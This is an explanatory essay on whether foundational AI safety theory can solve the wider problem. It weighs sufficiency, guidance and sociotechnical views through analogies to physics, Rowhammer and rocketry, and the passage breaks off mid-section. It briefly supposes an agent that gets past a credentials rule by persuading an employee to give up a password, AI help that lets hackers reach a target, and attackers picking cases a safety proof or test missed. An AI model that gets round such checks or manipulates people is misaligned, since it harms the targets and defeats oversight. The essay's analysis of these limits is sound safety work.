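# Can foundational AI safety theory solve the wider problem by itself?

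## The question, the four layers and the positions people hold

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Most people in the field build and test systems, study the people who use them, or work on regulation. A smaller group works on foundational theory, which consists of definitions, theorems and formal models of agents, goals, oversight and safety that don't depend on any particular system. Researchers disagree about how much of the safety problem such theory could solve. Some compare it with physics, which underlies every bridge and engine, and expect a correct theory of safe AI to solve most of the problem. Others think that engineering, human behaviour and institutions raise problems of their own that no theory of the AI system solves.

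Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. This goal is ambiguous because a traveller who asks an assistant for the cheapest flight may also intend to arrive on time. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Formal verification produces a machine-checked proof that a mathematical model of a system meets its specification.

Suppose a research group published a proof that an AI agent of a certain design never enters a computer without valid credentials. This rule is relatively easy to formalise, and Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, count a rule about credentials among those that people can already write down. Even with this proof, an engineer would still have to build the agent so that the running program, on real chips and networks, behaves as the model in the proof does. The agent could also get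 in without breaking the rule by persuading an employee to hand over a password, which is a valid credential. A rival firm might sell a faster agent with no proof. Some authority would also have to decide whether unproved agents may run and what happens to a firm that skips the check.

### Where the layers lie

These remaining issues belong to different layers of the problem. The bottom layer is foundational theory itself, which is far from complete. *How theory can help AI safety* is an essay by researchers in agent foundations, the mathematics of idealised agents, which is meant to clarify what aligning an advanced AI would require. The essay gives an example of an open problem: if an agent approximately maximises some measure of value, and the measure captures human values imperfectly, how good or bad is the future likely to be in the long run? Many researchers base their beliefs about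 AI risk on an answer to this question, but the essay acknowledges that no theorem yet provides one.

The engineering layer covers building, training, testing and running systems. A typical problem is that developers can only train a model on a stand-in for what people want, such as a learned score of human approval. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites experiments in which optimising such a score harder first improved the behaviour developers wanted and then made it worse.

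The social layer is how users, operators, competitors and the public behave around the systems. Großmann gives the example of a small hacking group that knows how to exploit familiar software but meets a target built on something unfamiliar. An AI system explains the architecture, interprets some logs and adapts some code. Each answer is permissible on its own, but together they remove the one obstacle that would have made the group give up.

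The institutional layer consists of the laws, regulators, standards, company rules and agreements that govern AI systems. Many public offices unintentionally rely on the effort of writing an application or a formal comment to limit how many they receive. Once AI makes it easy to file hundreds of them, these offices have a problem even if every filing is lawful and every AI system did what its user intended.

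These four layers are a convenience, and other authors divide the problem differently. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) uses three layers of evaluation: what a system can do, what happens when people interact with it, and its effect on society, the economy and the natural environment. For misinformation, a test of the model shows how often it produces false statements, a study of users shows whether they believe them, and only a study of the wider system shows whether trust in shared media suffers. The framework has no layer for theory because it is meant for evaluating existing systems. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues describe the boundaries between layers as gradual. They surveyed evaluations published up to October 2023 and found that most were at the capability layer and few at the other two.

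In *A Multilevel Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (Santa Clara University, 2022), Hou and Green sort the problem by whose values are at stake: individuals and families, organisations, nations, or the world. They set aside the technical half of alignment and address only the normative half, the choice of values. Their scheme is good at exposing conflicts that a purely technical one would miss. In their content moderation example, Facebook complied with every relevant American regulation but its platform still did harm, for which they cite the attacks on minorities in Myanmar.

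Even technical researchers draw the border between machine and society in different places. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, compared three research communities and found that each draws it at a different level of abstraction. Researchers who design automated vehicles, for instance, include the human driver in their mathematical models as a disturbance that the controller must withstand. A theorist of idealised agents treats the same driver as part of the outside world. So whether a problem lies "beyond theory" depends partly on how much of the world researchers have chosen to model.

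### What it means for one layer to follow from another

People who say that solutions at the higher layers follow from the foundations may have any of three things in mind:

1. The lower level *fixes* the higher one. Two situations that agree in every lower-level fact cannot differ at the higher level.
2. Someone with finite time, data and computing power can *derive* the higher level from the lower.
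3. Knowing the lower level is *enough in practice*. Whoever has that knowledge will reach a solution without much independent work higher up.

Weather shows how far these can come apart. Leave quantum effects aside, and the laws of motion together with the state of the air today fix whether it will rain in Lisbon in thirty days. Now suppose, for illustration, that any error in measuring today's air doubles every two days. Thirty days is fifteen doublings, which multiplies the error by 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768. An error of a thousandth of a degree becomes one of about 33 degrees, and long before that the forecast is worth no more than a glance at the calendar. Halving the error of every instrument on Earth would buy two more days. The rain follows from the physics in the sense of being fixed by it, yet nobody can derive it, and a farmer who has mastered fluid dynamics must still plan the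 harvest from climate records and an insurance policy. (The physicist Philip Anderson made the gap between fixing and deriving famous within his own subject.)

*How theory can help AI safety* uses the same example to draw a more hopeful conclusion. Chaos theory, combined with observations of what kind of system the weather is, shows how quickly forecasts lose accuracy, and so gives a firm reason not to attempt a forecast a month ahead. Theory could not provide the derivation in this case, but it did show that the derivation was out of reach, which is worth knowing before anyone pays for the instruments.

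Something similar holds for AI systems. The numbers inside a trained network, together with its input and any random draws, fix its output, but proving from those numbers that the network *never* does a certain thing is a different problem. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims to prove that checking whether a system is safe is coNP-complete. Roughly, this means that anyone can quickly confirm a harmful case once it is found, but no known method can efficiently rule out all such cases for every system. The paper concludes that no system can be both AI and "safety-critical" in the engineer's sense, which goes well beyond what a complexity result supports. Großmann reviews a family of such results and reads them more carefully. They concern the worst case, so some restricted systems may still be easy to check, and a designer can choose to build one of those.

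The comparison with physics also makes AI theory seem more complete than it is. Physics covers the bridge, the river and the bodies of the people who build the bridge, so it is at least plausible that physical facts determine everything else about the bridge. A theory of AI agents covers only the agents, leaving out the tired employee with the password, the rival firm and the regulator. Two societies could therefore run exactly the same provably compliant agent and fare quite differently. Unless a theorist includes people and institutions in the model, the foundations don't settle the rest, even in the weak sense of determining it.

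### The positions

The *sufficiency claim* holds that once the foundational theory is right, solutions at the other layers follow with no independent work there. Hardly anyone defends it in that pure form, though Tegmark and Omohundro come close. They call mathematical proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, and they want hardware that won't run any program without a proof of compliance. They think networks of "provable contracts", rules that secure hardware enforces before an action takes place, might "completely eliminate social dilemmas". But they also call for global industry standards and enormous work on the social design of the contracts, and they warn that "no amount of technical AI safety work will suffice" if the first company to build a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) captures its own government. They want to extend mathematical proof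 to institutions, which would itself be new work at the institutional layer.

In *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike imagines a once-and-for-all solution that sounds like the sufficiency claim but includes more than foundational theory. Once it is found, "all we need to do" is get it implemented everywhere. Leike himself puts that phrase in quotation marks, and he adds that nobody knows whether such a solution exists. It would have four parts: a formal theory of alignment, a process for eliciting people's values, training techniques, and tools for formal verification. Only the formal theory is plainly foundational, since eliciting values from everyone is in large part social and institutional work, and training is engineering.

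Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), writes in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future "we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months". This is very nearly the third meaning above, that knowledge would be enough in practice. But the textbook he imagines contains the simple ideas that turned out to work robustly, such as a small change in neural network design that took decades to discover, validate and popularise, so it holds tested engineering as much as theorems. He also argues that one aligned system would not end the danger unless it did something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an unaligned one.

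Großmann also finds the once-and-for-all picture in a current MIRI statement, which calls for a stop to AI development "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". MIRI makes a solution the condition for resuming development but does not quite say that nothing else would be needed, so Großmann's reading, though natural, is stronger than the text.

Researchers in agent foundations more often hold the *guidance claim* that theory is needed to direct work at the other layers but does not replace it. *How theory can help AI safety* describes how theory might do this. In the most favourable case, researchers calculate an answer and implement it directly, as Newton's mechanics allowed for the path of a cannonball, but the essay presents this as unlikely for agent foundations. The hope is for results that show what is possible, rule out hopeless lines of work, or describe behaviour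 in broad terms. Computer scientists already use results of the last kind. A programmer who learns that an algorithm's running time grows with the cube of its input size looks for a better one without calculating the time in seconds. For AI, the essay gives the hypothetical example of a proof that some training method yields, with non-zero probability, an agent that accepts correction. Further work would then have to put a lower bound on that probability and turn the result into advice about training code.

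The essay's historical examples support its claim that theory *can* help guide work, but they cannot establish the stronger claim that theory is *needed* and that work without it would go astray. Establishing that claim would require looking at how engineering fared when it went ahead without a theory.

Another view is that theory and social measures can partly substitute for each other. If nobody understands how to align a powerful system, governments can forbid people to build it. MIRI moved in this direction in 2023. Its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* gives as an objective an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until human knowledge has caught up. A reader commented under the update on the Effective Altruism Forum, "If we can't speed up alignment work, we have to slow down capabilities work." *The Alignment Trap* presents a related choice between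 limiting what AI systems can do until verification becomes feasible and accepting that some risk will remain. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also allows for such trade-offs in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, where an acceptable approach may involve some loss of speed or some delay.

Technical safeguards can also substitute for legal ones. In Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, a machine obeys because its hardware cannot do otherwise, so its obedience does not depend on the threat of a court. How far one layer can replace another is disputed. Leike expects that slowing capabilities research enough would be prohibitively difficult. Yudkowsky objects that if powerful actors hold back together while chips and algorithms keep improving, they only postpone the deadline. On that view, a halt gives researchers more time to work on theory but does not replace that work.

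The remaining position is that safety is a property of the whole *sociotechnical* system, whose behaviour depends on people and organisations as well as machines. Weidinger and colleagues take this idea from system safety, a branch of safety engineering, and conclude that testing the technical parts alone cannot determine whether an AI system is safe. Großmann puts the view in its most general form, arguing that aligned individual systems can make up a harmful collective, and that an aligned collective can still do harm once it meets institutions and shifting incentives, so people have to establish safety again at each level. He cites a study in which organisations of AI agents trained to follow written ethical principles met business goals better than single agents did, but scored worse on ethics. He admits that the evidence doesn't fully support his thesis, because none of the studies he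 cites showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The studies do show that current safety training of single agents doesn't reliably carry over to groups.

Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger put the point more bluntly in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety* (2023), writing that "safety is a human and social concern, not a technical one". Their examples are seatbelts and crash-test dummies that engineers designed around the average male body, and pulse oximeters (clip-on devices that measure oxygen in the blood) whose makers failed to ensure accurate readings for patients with darker skin. Both failures were serious, but the remedies, a better dummy and a better calibration, were largely technical once engineers knew whom to protect and on whom to test. The examples therefore support a narrower claim, that the specifications depended on facts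 and judgements that engineering had not supplied. Vallor and Luger's argument is stronger when they ask *whose* values and intentions an AI system should follow, because calibration cannot settle that question.

Research described as "sociotechnical" does not always study society. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a literature review, counts 32 papers that define such alignment in terms of safety constraints, often meaning that a model reliably refuses harmful requests. The social part of these papers tends to be a list of harmful prompts and a scoring guide, frequently taken from older datasets without checking whether they suit the people who will use the system.

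People who hold these positions can keep arguing in the abstract without answering one another, because each position has examples that suit it. Cases in which people had a theory and tried to use it are a better test. For each case, we can ask what the theory settled, what people had to supply from elsewhere before anything worked, and whether more or better theory could have supplied it. The last question is the hardest to answer because the missing piece may be of different kinds. Sometimes it is a derivation that a theorist could have made but had not. Sometimes it is a measurement, which a theory can show is needed but cannot replace, and sometimes it is a decision about whose interests count, which people would still have to make even with a complete theory.

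## From particle physics to freezing water and bridges

People who hope for a theory of safe AI often compare it to physics, which has a theory that covers nearly everything an engineer works with. Steve Omohundro, who wrote *Provably safe systems* with Max Tegmark, made the comparison at length in a 2024 discussion on the online forum LessWrong. He was answering Andrew Dickson, who doubts that formal verification can give strong guarantees about AI in the physical world. Dickson had written that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Omohundro replied that we do have one for the fundamental laws of physics.

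He argues that known physics describes everything in ordinary human experience. Each branch of engineering has its own models above that physics, and each model rests on the one below. A chip designer, for example, thinks about digital circuits. The circuits rest on a physical layout of wires and transistors, which rests on electrodynamics and the physics of solids. If the designer follows the manufacturer's design rules, the chip behaves like the digital circuit, so the designer doesn't have to think about electrons.

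Bridges make this persuasive. According to one comment in the discussion, the world has five million of them. Engineers design them with equations, simulations and tables of material properties, and they know where those stop applying. Collapses are rare enough to make the news. An AI system that designs bridges could follow the same rules. If someone wrote both the rules and the proposed design in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, the statement "this design obeys the rules" would become a theorem.

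Such a theorem wouldn't establish that the bridge stays up. That depends on the rules, which Omohundro says come from a mixture of physics and experiment. The engineering handbook he cites is full of differential equations for gears and springs, but it also has tables of measured values for the viscosity of lubricants and the fatigue loads of ball bearings. He says that more detailed physics reduces the number of experiments needed. Sometimes a disaster serves as the experiment. The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, twisted apart in 1940 in a wind of about 40 miles an hour, four months after it opened. Existing physics could explain the collapse, but designers of the time treated wind as a steady sideways push and left out how moving air and a flexible deck can amplify each other's motion.

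### Carroll's core theory

Omohundro takes his claim about known physics from the physicist Sean Carroll. In *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Knowledge* (2015), Carroll sorts phenomena into levels and draws arrows to show what depends on what. The bottom level is the underlying reality, which might be string theory or something nobody has thought of yet. The middle level is quantum field theory, the framework in which physicists describe particles as vibrations of fields. This level contains the *core theory* and perhaps some undiscovered particles and forces. The core theory is Frank Wilczek's name for the Standard Model of particle physics together with general relativity. The top level contains everyday life and, separately, astrophysics and cosmology.

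Carroll crosses out two of the arrows because undiscovered particles and dark matter have no effect on everyday life, and the underlying reality affects it only through the core theory. Whatever physicists eventually discover about that underlying reality will therefore not change how a bridge behaves.

The argument against undiscovered particles relies on crossing symmetry, a feature of quantum field theory. Roughly, if an unknown particle could push on electrons strongly enough to affect everyday life, then the same interaction, with its parts rearranged, would let physicists create that particle by colliding ordinary ones. They have run many such collisions and haven't found it.

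The claim excludes black holes, neutron stars and the early universe, and it covers energies only up to about 10<sup>11</sup> electronvolts. A chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts, so chemistry is some ten billion times below that limit. One participant in the 2024 discussion objected that cosmic rays above the limit reach the Earth all the time. Omohundro answered that most cosmic rays don't come close to it. Detectors recorded 27 events above 5.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> electronvolts between 2004 and 2007, but an adversary would find such particles extremely hard to produce. The most powerful collider on Earth needs 27 kilometres of superconducting magnets to reach 1.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> electronvolts.

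The same participant had a better objection. Nobody can calculate what the core theory predicts about turbulence or the strength of an alloy, so if the theory got these wrong, nobody would know. The participant compared this to Newton's theory of gravity, whose small errors supposedly looked like noise until relativity explained them. That history isn't quite right, because astronomers noticed in the 1850s that Mercury's orbit drifted from Newton's prediction, half a century before Einstein explained why. Still, a prediction nobody has worked out can't count as a success. The best reply in the discussion was that it is very hard even to write down a new force that would affect large lumps of matter but leave no trace in precise measurements of small ones. Experimenters know, for example, that the charges of the electron and the proton cancel to about one part in 10<sup>21</sup>.

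Carroll claims less than some of his readers do. Replying to critics in *Seriously, The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Really Are Completely Understood* (*Discover* magazine, 2010), he wrote that things obey laws and that physicists know what those laws are in the everyday regime. He added that he was making no deep point about the meaning of "understanding". His claim is about what determines everyday events, and it leaves open whether anyone can derive those events from the laws.

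### Deriving the freezing point of water

Two participants in the same discussion later argued about deriving higher-level facts from particle physics, using water as the example. One, who had worked in molecular dynamics, said that a magical computer with unlimited power could calculate the right freezing point from the Standard Model, with no adjustable parameters. The other thought this missed how physicists actually get from one level to the next.

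The defender began by discarding the forces that cannot matter. The weak force causes certain radioactive decays but has no noticeable effect on water. General relativity reduces to Newton's gravity, which is negligible between molecules. The gravitational energy of two neighbouring water molecules is roughly 10<sup>32</sup> times smaller than the energy of the hydrogen bond between them. Nobody includes gravity in a simulation of freezing water, and the omission can be justified from the theory itself.

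The next step is to simulate quarks and the gluons that bind them. Physicists do this on a grid of points in space and time, a method called lattice QCD, and with a supercomputer they get the mass of the proton about right. This is enough for the hydrogen nucleus, which is a single proton. But an oxygen nucleus contains 16 protons and neutrons, and a quick search by the defender suggested that such simulations could handle about two. So physicists make the first serious approximation, treating the nucleus as a collection of protons and neutrons instead of tracking individual quarks. These protons and neutrons interact by exchanging pions, which are particles made of a quark and an antiquark. From there physicists reach the shell model, in which protons and neutrons fill energy levels much as electrons do in an atom.

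Given the nuclei, only electrons and light remain, and quantum electrodynamics describes how they behave. Two very different ways of measuring the theory's central constant agree to one part in 10<sup>8</sup>. That is like measuring the distance from Boston to San Francisco by two methods and getting answers four centimetres apart. For atoms with two electrons, calculation and experiment still agree to within parts per million.

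A glass of water has many more than two electrons, so the last step requires another approximation. Researchers run *ab initio* simulations, which start from known laws and contain no parameters fitted to the material. The defender said their results are compatible with the properties of bulk materials, but wasn't sure whether these included the freezing point of water.

The sceptic had already objected to the idea of such a ladder. Physicists make one set of simplifying assumptions for optical fibre, another for friction and another for semiconductors, and no general method produces the right set for a new problem. Often they skip the lower rungs and fit a model to measurements at the level they care about, which tends to be more accurate than building up from below. Where engineers have no good abstraction, they overbuild to damp out whatever they can't model. As a thought experiment, the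 sceptic then imagined a highly educated person who knows quantum field theory but has never seen water freeze. The sceptic thought this person would have no idea of the details of how water freezes under pressure, where it can form unfamiliar solids such as Ice VII.

In response, the defender worked through the steps from quarks to water and also addressed a related suspicion that researchers who advertise a calculation "from first principles" try one approximation after another until they get the known answer. The defender's evidence against this was density functional theory, which for decades was nearly the only computationally practical way to calculate the band gap of a semiconductor (the energy an electron needs before it can carry current). The calculated band gaps were always too small, and everybody knew it. If researchers had been quietly adjusting their methods to match experiment,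 the error would have disappeared.

This is good evidence that researchers in the field are honest. It also supports the sceptic's argument, because they knew that the calculated gaps were too small only by comparing them with measurements of real semiconductors.

The defender and the sceptic were mostly talking about different things, and both are probably right. The defender said the argument was only about the magical computer, and probably agreed with the sceptic about formal verification. The sceptic was talking about what people can work out with the computers and lifetimes they have, which matters more to anyone who has to build something. But the sceptic underrates the fact that at many of these steps physicists know what they are leaving out and can estimate how much it matters, as they can with gravity between water molecules. An approximation with a known error is very useful,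 even if experiments guided people to it.

### Reducing and reconstructing

Half a century earlier, Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, had named the two claims at issue in this disagreement. He fully accepted the "reductionist" hypothesis that all ordinary matter obeys the same few fundamental laws, but rejected the "constructionist" hypothesis that someone who knows those laws can reconstruct the universe from them.

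Anderson's simplest example is ammonia, which he worked with as a graduate student. Chemists describe the molecule as a pyramid with nitrogen at the tip and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen is negatively charged and the hydrogens positively, so the molecule should have an electric dipole, with a negative end and a positive end. But he was being taught at the time that nothing has an electric dipole.

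The proof he was learning applies only to stationary states, which do not change with time. In quantum mechanics, a stationary state must be as symmetrical as the laws that govern it, and these laws are the same for the pyramid and its mirror image. A single ammonia pyramid is not a stationary state, because the nitrogen tunnels through the triangle of hydrogens to the other side about 30 billion times a second. The stationary state is an equal mixture of the two pyramids and has no dipole, as the proof requires.

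Anderson then goes through heavier molecules. Hydrogen phosphide, twice as heavy as ammonia, flips at a tenth of the rate. In theory, phosphorus trifluoride should flip too, but too slowly for experimenters to measure. Sugar, with about 40 atoms, never flips, and every sugar molecule that a living organism makes spirals in the same direction. The same laws govern all these molecules, but the symmetry of those laws no longer helps predict the shape of a molecule as large as sugar. Anderson challenges the reader to predict the flipping of ammonia from quantum mechanics without using the pyramid shape as an intermediate step, even though no stationary state has that shape.

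Superconductivity bears more directly on whether better theory could have supplied what was missing. Physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain it 30 years before anyone did. Refining those laws would not have helped, because they still needed a different kind of theory, about how very large numbers of electrons behave together. That theory proved productive, and Anderson doubts that Josephson would have discovered the effect named after him without it. The example shows that theory can help, but it doesn't support the idea that getting the foundations right makes the rest follow.

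Anderson was wary of carrying the lesson too far. He wrote that there may be no useful parallel between how complexity appears in physics and how it appears in biology and culture, except that taking a system apart is generally much easier than putting one together from its parts.

The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt has applied the idea to AI anyway. He argues that machine learning systems have changed in kind as they have grown, and that we should expect more such changes. He uses this argument to judge between two camps, which he calls Engineering and Philosophy. The Engineering camp looks at problems in existing systems and asks which will get worse. The Philosophy camp reasons about very advanced systems through thought experiments, such as Nick Bostrom's AI that pursues making paperclips at the expense of everything else.

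Anderson warned people who start from fundamental laws, whereas Steinhardt mostly warns engineers. If scale brings new behaviour, some important failures won't exist in any current system, and they may arrive too quickly for anyone to wait and see. So thought experiments deserve weight, and presumably theory does too. But Steinhardt also thinks the Philosophy camp undervalues data. His main disagreement with it is that he expects well-chosen experiments on current systems to reveal a surprising amount about future ones. A theorist who has never seen the larger system is in much the same position as the physicist who has never seen ice, so Steinhardt's view is close to the guidance claim and offers little to anyone who hopes theory will be sufficient.

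### Bounds without simulation

Some of this difficulty can be avoided. A participant in the 2024 discussion argued that even if everything is calculable in principle, nobody can usefully calculate the future of a complex system, let alone a neural network the size of a brain. Omohundro replied that simulating a system is only one way to prove things about it. He gave the example of a harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on a spring.

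Let the weight have mass *m*, position *x*, velocity *v* and acceleration *a*, and let the spring have stiffness *k*. The spring pulls the weight back towards the middle, so *ma* = −*kx*. The total energy is

E = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*²

and it changes at the rate *mva* + *kxv* = *v*(*ma* + *kx*), which is zero. So the energy never changes. Now suppose that the weight is one kilogram, the stiffness is 100 newtons per metre, and someone pulls the weight 10 centimetres to one side and lets go. The energy is half a joule. Since neither term can be negative, the weight will never go further out than 10 centimetres or move faster than one metre per second. This holds for as long as the equation does, and nobody had to follow a single swing.

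In a narrow sense, a neural network also has a quantity like this. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a number *a* and then by a number *b*, and training adjusts both numbers to reduce the error. If the adjustments are infinitely small, *a* changes at the rate −*bg* and *b* at the rate −*ag*, where *g* is how steeply the error rises with the product *ab*. Then *a*² − *b*² changes at the rate −2*abg* + 2*abg*, which is zero, so training conserves it as exactly as the spring conserves energy.

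Unfortunately, the fixed quantity *a*² − *b*² is no use for safety. If it is zero, *a* and *b* are equal in size, but the network might multiply its input by one or by a million. The spring's energy limits its motion because it is a sum of squares, so neither part can grow without the other shrinking, whereas both parts of a difference can grow together without limit. A finished language model also has fixed quantities, such as the sum of the probabilities it gives to possible next words, which is one whether the model is writing a recipe or a threat.

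Engineers can also bound a network directly by tracking the range of values each number inside it could take. These ranges easily become too wide. Omohundro gives the example of *x* − *x*, where *x* lies between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but the simplest method treats the two occurrences of *x* as unrelated and returns a range from −1 to 1. Better methods fix this example. But he concedes that trying to bound a complex network may not be fruitful, and would rather require the AI to produce a simpler program for the task, along with a proof that the program meets the safety requirements.

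For societies the prospects look worse. Energy conservation applies to them too, and Omohundro suggests using physics to calculate how much time and energy an AI would need to create conditions in which known physics fails, such as a black hole. That's a real bound, but most harms fall well within it. A phone call that persuades an employee to give away a password takes about as much energy as any other call. Accounting also has a conserved quantity, since a payment between accounts leaves the total unchanged. But this holds only because banks and auditors enforce it, and the total is the same whether the money went to a supplier or a fraudster.

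### Rowhammer

Where nature provides no useful limit, engineers can build one in, such as a rule that an AI agent must never access a computer without valid credentials. That limit depends on all the levels underneath it.

A memory chip stores each bit as electric charge in a cell. In the digital model of the chip, reading one cell doesn't affect its neighbours, but in a real chip, repeatedly accessing certain cells can disturb the charge nearby and flip bits that the program never accessed. Attackers can use this to extract cryptographic keys. Omohundro himself cites this attack, called Rowhammer, as an example of an adversary exploiting physical effects beneath the digital level. The problem has grown as manufacturers have packed memory cells closer together, and he thinks the attackers are beating the countermeasures.

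Rowhammer can defeat a program with a flawless proof, because the proof assumes that memory keeps its contents. The weak point was a step between two levels, not anyone's understanding of the laws of electricity. That step worked for ordinary programs but failed for a program designed to break it. This is a large difference between computer security and the physics of water. An approximation for water has to hold under the conditions physicists care about, and no adversary is searching for conditions under which it fails.

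Omohundro's remedy is more theory, starting with a formal electrodynamic model of Rowhammer and a provable description of every access pattern that causes it. AI systems would then rewrite programs so that they provably avoid those patterns. This might well work for Rowhammer. Theorists could have derived such a model earlier, though they would still have needed measurements from actual chips to know how easily the cells leak. But the remedy would cover only a weakness that someone has already found. Omohundro sees the general difficulty and illustrates it with steel beams. A mechanical engineer's model assumes that steel has certain elastic properties, and an adversary could make the model wrong by tampering with how the beams are made. Omohundro therefore says that formal models must also cover the ways their assumptions could fail.

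Omohundro would extend this to every higher level. He wants manufacturers of self-driving cars to provide machine-checkable certificates, backed by a formal model of every relevant level. The harms he has in mind include someone taking control of several vehicles and blocking roads for extortion, which involves criminal behaviour as much as engines and software.

### Whether AI safety has a tested base theory

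In physics, the search for deeper assumptions ends, at least for practical purposes. Someone who doubts the digital model of a chip can check it against electrodynamics, and someone who doubts electrodynamics can check it against the core theory, which experimenters have spent decades trying to disprove. What would serve as that foundation for AI?

Engineers chose the arithmetic underlying a neural network, so they already know its rules, whereas the physics underlying a bridge had to be discovered by experiment. That arithmetic fixes what the network does, but the water example also had intermediate levels, such as nuclei and molecules, with tests at each stage. Researchers who study the insides of networks have proposed various intermediate objects, but so far none leads, with known errors at each step, from multiplications and additions to a statement such as "this system will not deceive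 its users".

Theories of idealised agents don't fill this gap, because they define goals and choices directly, a little as thermodynamics defines heat and pressure without mentioning atoms. That is a legitimate way to do science, but scientists came to trust thermodynamics through measurements on real gases. No comparable measurements connect theorems about idealised agents to the networks that companies train.

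Omohundro mentions a fallback that requires no base theory. Engineers can get statistical guarantees from experiments alone, provided that the test cases come from the same distribution as the cases the system will meet in use. If a system passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand uses. The same-distribution condition is hard to meet when people are involved. Printing a ball bearing's fatigue load in a handbook doesn't change the load, but attackers can read a system's handbook and choose cases that nobody tested.

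So AI safety has no tested base theory in the sense that bridge building has one. Even if it did, the sufficiency claim would be doubtful, because engineers who had the best-tested theory in existence still had to measure lubricants and learn from the Tacoma Narrows collapse. The comparison supports the guidance claim much better, because engineers could use physics to work out which effects they could ignore and roughly how far to trust each approximation. But they could do this because people had already checked the physics against the world. Rocketry is another favourite comparison among AI theorists, and its pioneers could likewise rely on mechanics that astronomers had been testing for more than two centuries.

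## Rockets and steam engines: theory before practice and after it

People who want theory first often cite spaceflight, because Newton published the laws that govern a flight to the Moon in 1687, nearly three centuries before anyone landed there. People who doubt them often cite steam engines, which had been pumping water out of mines for more than a hundred years before anyone published a good theory of them.

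### The Rocket Alignment Problem

Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018) is a dialogue set in a world where engineers build aircraft without Newtonian physics. Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, a fictional version of MIRI. Alfonso, who is sceptical of her work, has heard people worry that spaceplanes might attack cities or be controlled by evil spirits. Beth has the more mundane worry that, as far as she can tell, nobody knows which way to point a rocket so that it reaches the Moon.

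A rocket pointed straight at the Moon would miss it. The Moon moves at about a kilometre per second, so during a three-day flight it travels some 260,000 kilometres, about 75 times its own width. Gravity also bends the rocket's path the whole way.

Alfonso expects engineers to sort such things out as they go, and he can't see the point of the institute's research. Its researchers study how fast a cannon would have to fire a ball for the ball to circle the Earth forever, if the Earth were a perfect sphere with no air. Alfonso objects that nobody plans to travel by cannon and that circling the Earth won't get anyone to the Moon. Beth sees the cannonball problem as a way to become less confused about trajectories, not as a design. Everyone in her world is so confused about them that they can't explain why the Earth doesn't fall into the Sun. She wouldn't advise rocket engineers to build anything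 from the institute's current papers.

The essay claims that engineers who lack certain ideas will miss the Moon however good their engines are, and that studying a problem too simple to be real can be a way to get those ideas. It doesn't claim that theory builds rockets. The cannonball example supports this. To stay at the same height, the ball must fall as fast as the ground curves away, which requires *v*²/*R* = *g*, where *v* is the ball's speed, *R* is the Earth's radius and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With *R* at 6,370 kilometres and *g* at 9.8 metres per second squared, *v* is 7.9 kilometres per second. Real satellites in low orbit move at nearly that speed, so a puzzle about an impossible cannon gives a key number for designing a real launcher.

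Beth can't lose the argument in the dialogue, because every reader knows Newton was right. We know that the ideas she is looking for exist, that they are fairly simple, and that studying cannonballs leads to them. Alfonso has no way of knowing this. In AI alignment, the two sides disagree about whether there is an equivalent of Newtonian mechanics to find. One could write a similar dialogue set in 1710, in which a theorist urges Thomas Newcomen to stop working on his steam engine until somebody understands what heat is. Readers of that dialogue would know that Newcomen built a working engine without a correct theory of heat.

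### The rocket equation

Rocketry also has a theory of its own, and it fits on one line. A rocket moves forward by throwing exhaust backwards. Suppose that it has mass *m* and throws out a little exhaust at speed *u* relative to itself. The momentum that the exhaust carries backwards equals the momentum the rocket gains, so *m dv* = −*u dm*. Adding up these small pushes from the full mass *m*₀ to the mass *m*₁ that remains when the fuel runs out gives

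Δv = *u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁), or *m*₀/*m*₁ = e<sup>Δv/*u*</sup>

where Δv is the total change in speed. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published this equation in 1903. A launcher has to fight gravity and air resistance on the way up, so engineers allow about 9.4 kilometres per second for reaching low orbit instead of 7.9. The rest depends on the speed of the exhaust:

| Exhaust speed | Mass ratio *m*₀/*m*₁ | What remains of a 100-tonne rocket |
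|---|---|---|
| 1.0 km/s (generous for gunpowder) | about 12,000 | about 8 kg |
| 3.0 km/s (roughly kerosene and liquid oxygen) | about 23 | 4.4 tonnes |
| 4.4 km/s (roughly liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen) | about 8.5 | 11.8 tonnes |

The first row rules out gunpowder without anyone having to build a gunpowder rocket, because eight kilograms wouldn't be enough for the casing. We should expect results of this kind if the guidance claim is true.

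The equation also shows why it helps to build rockets in stages. Suppose that tanks and engines weigh a tenth as much as the fuel they carry. At an exhaust speed of 3.0 kilometres per second, a 100-tonne rocket must burn 95.6 tonnes of fuel to reach orbit, which leaves 4.4 tonnes for everything else. Its tanks and engines would weigh nearly 9.6 tonnes, so it can't reach orbit even with nothing on board. A 100-tonne rocket with the same type of fuel and the same materials can carry a payload of about 1.7 tonnes if it has two stages that each supply half the speed, and drops the first when its tanks are empty.

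### What the equation leaves open

The LessWrong post *An extended rocket alignment analogy* fills in the parts Yudkowsky left out of his comparison. It argues that we needed Newtonian mechanics to reach the Moon, but that it was "not sufficient" because many of the other problems were at least as hard.

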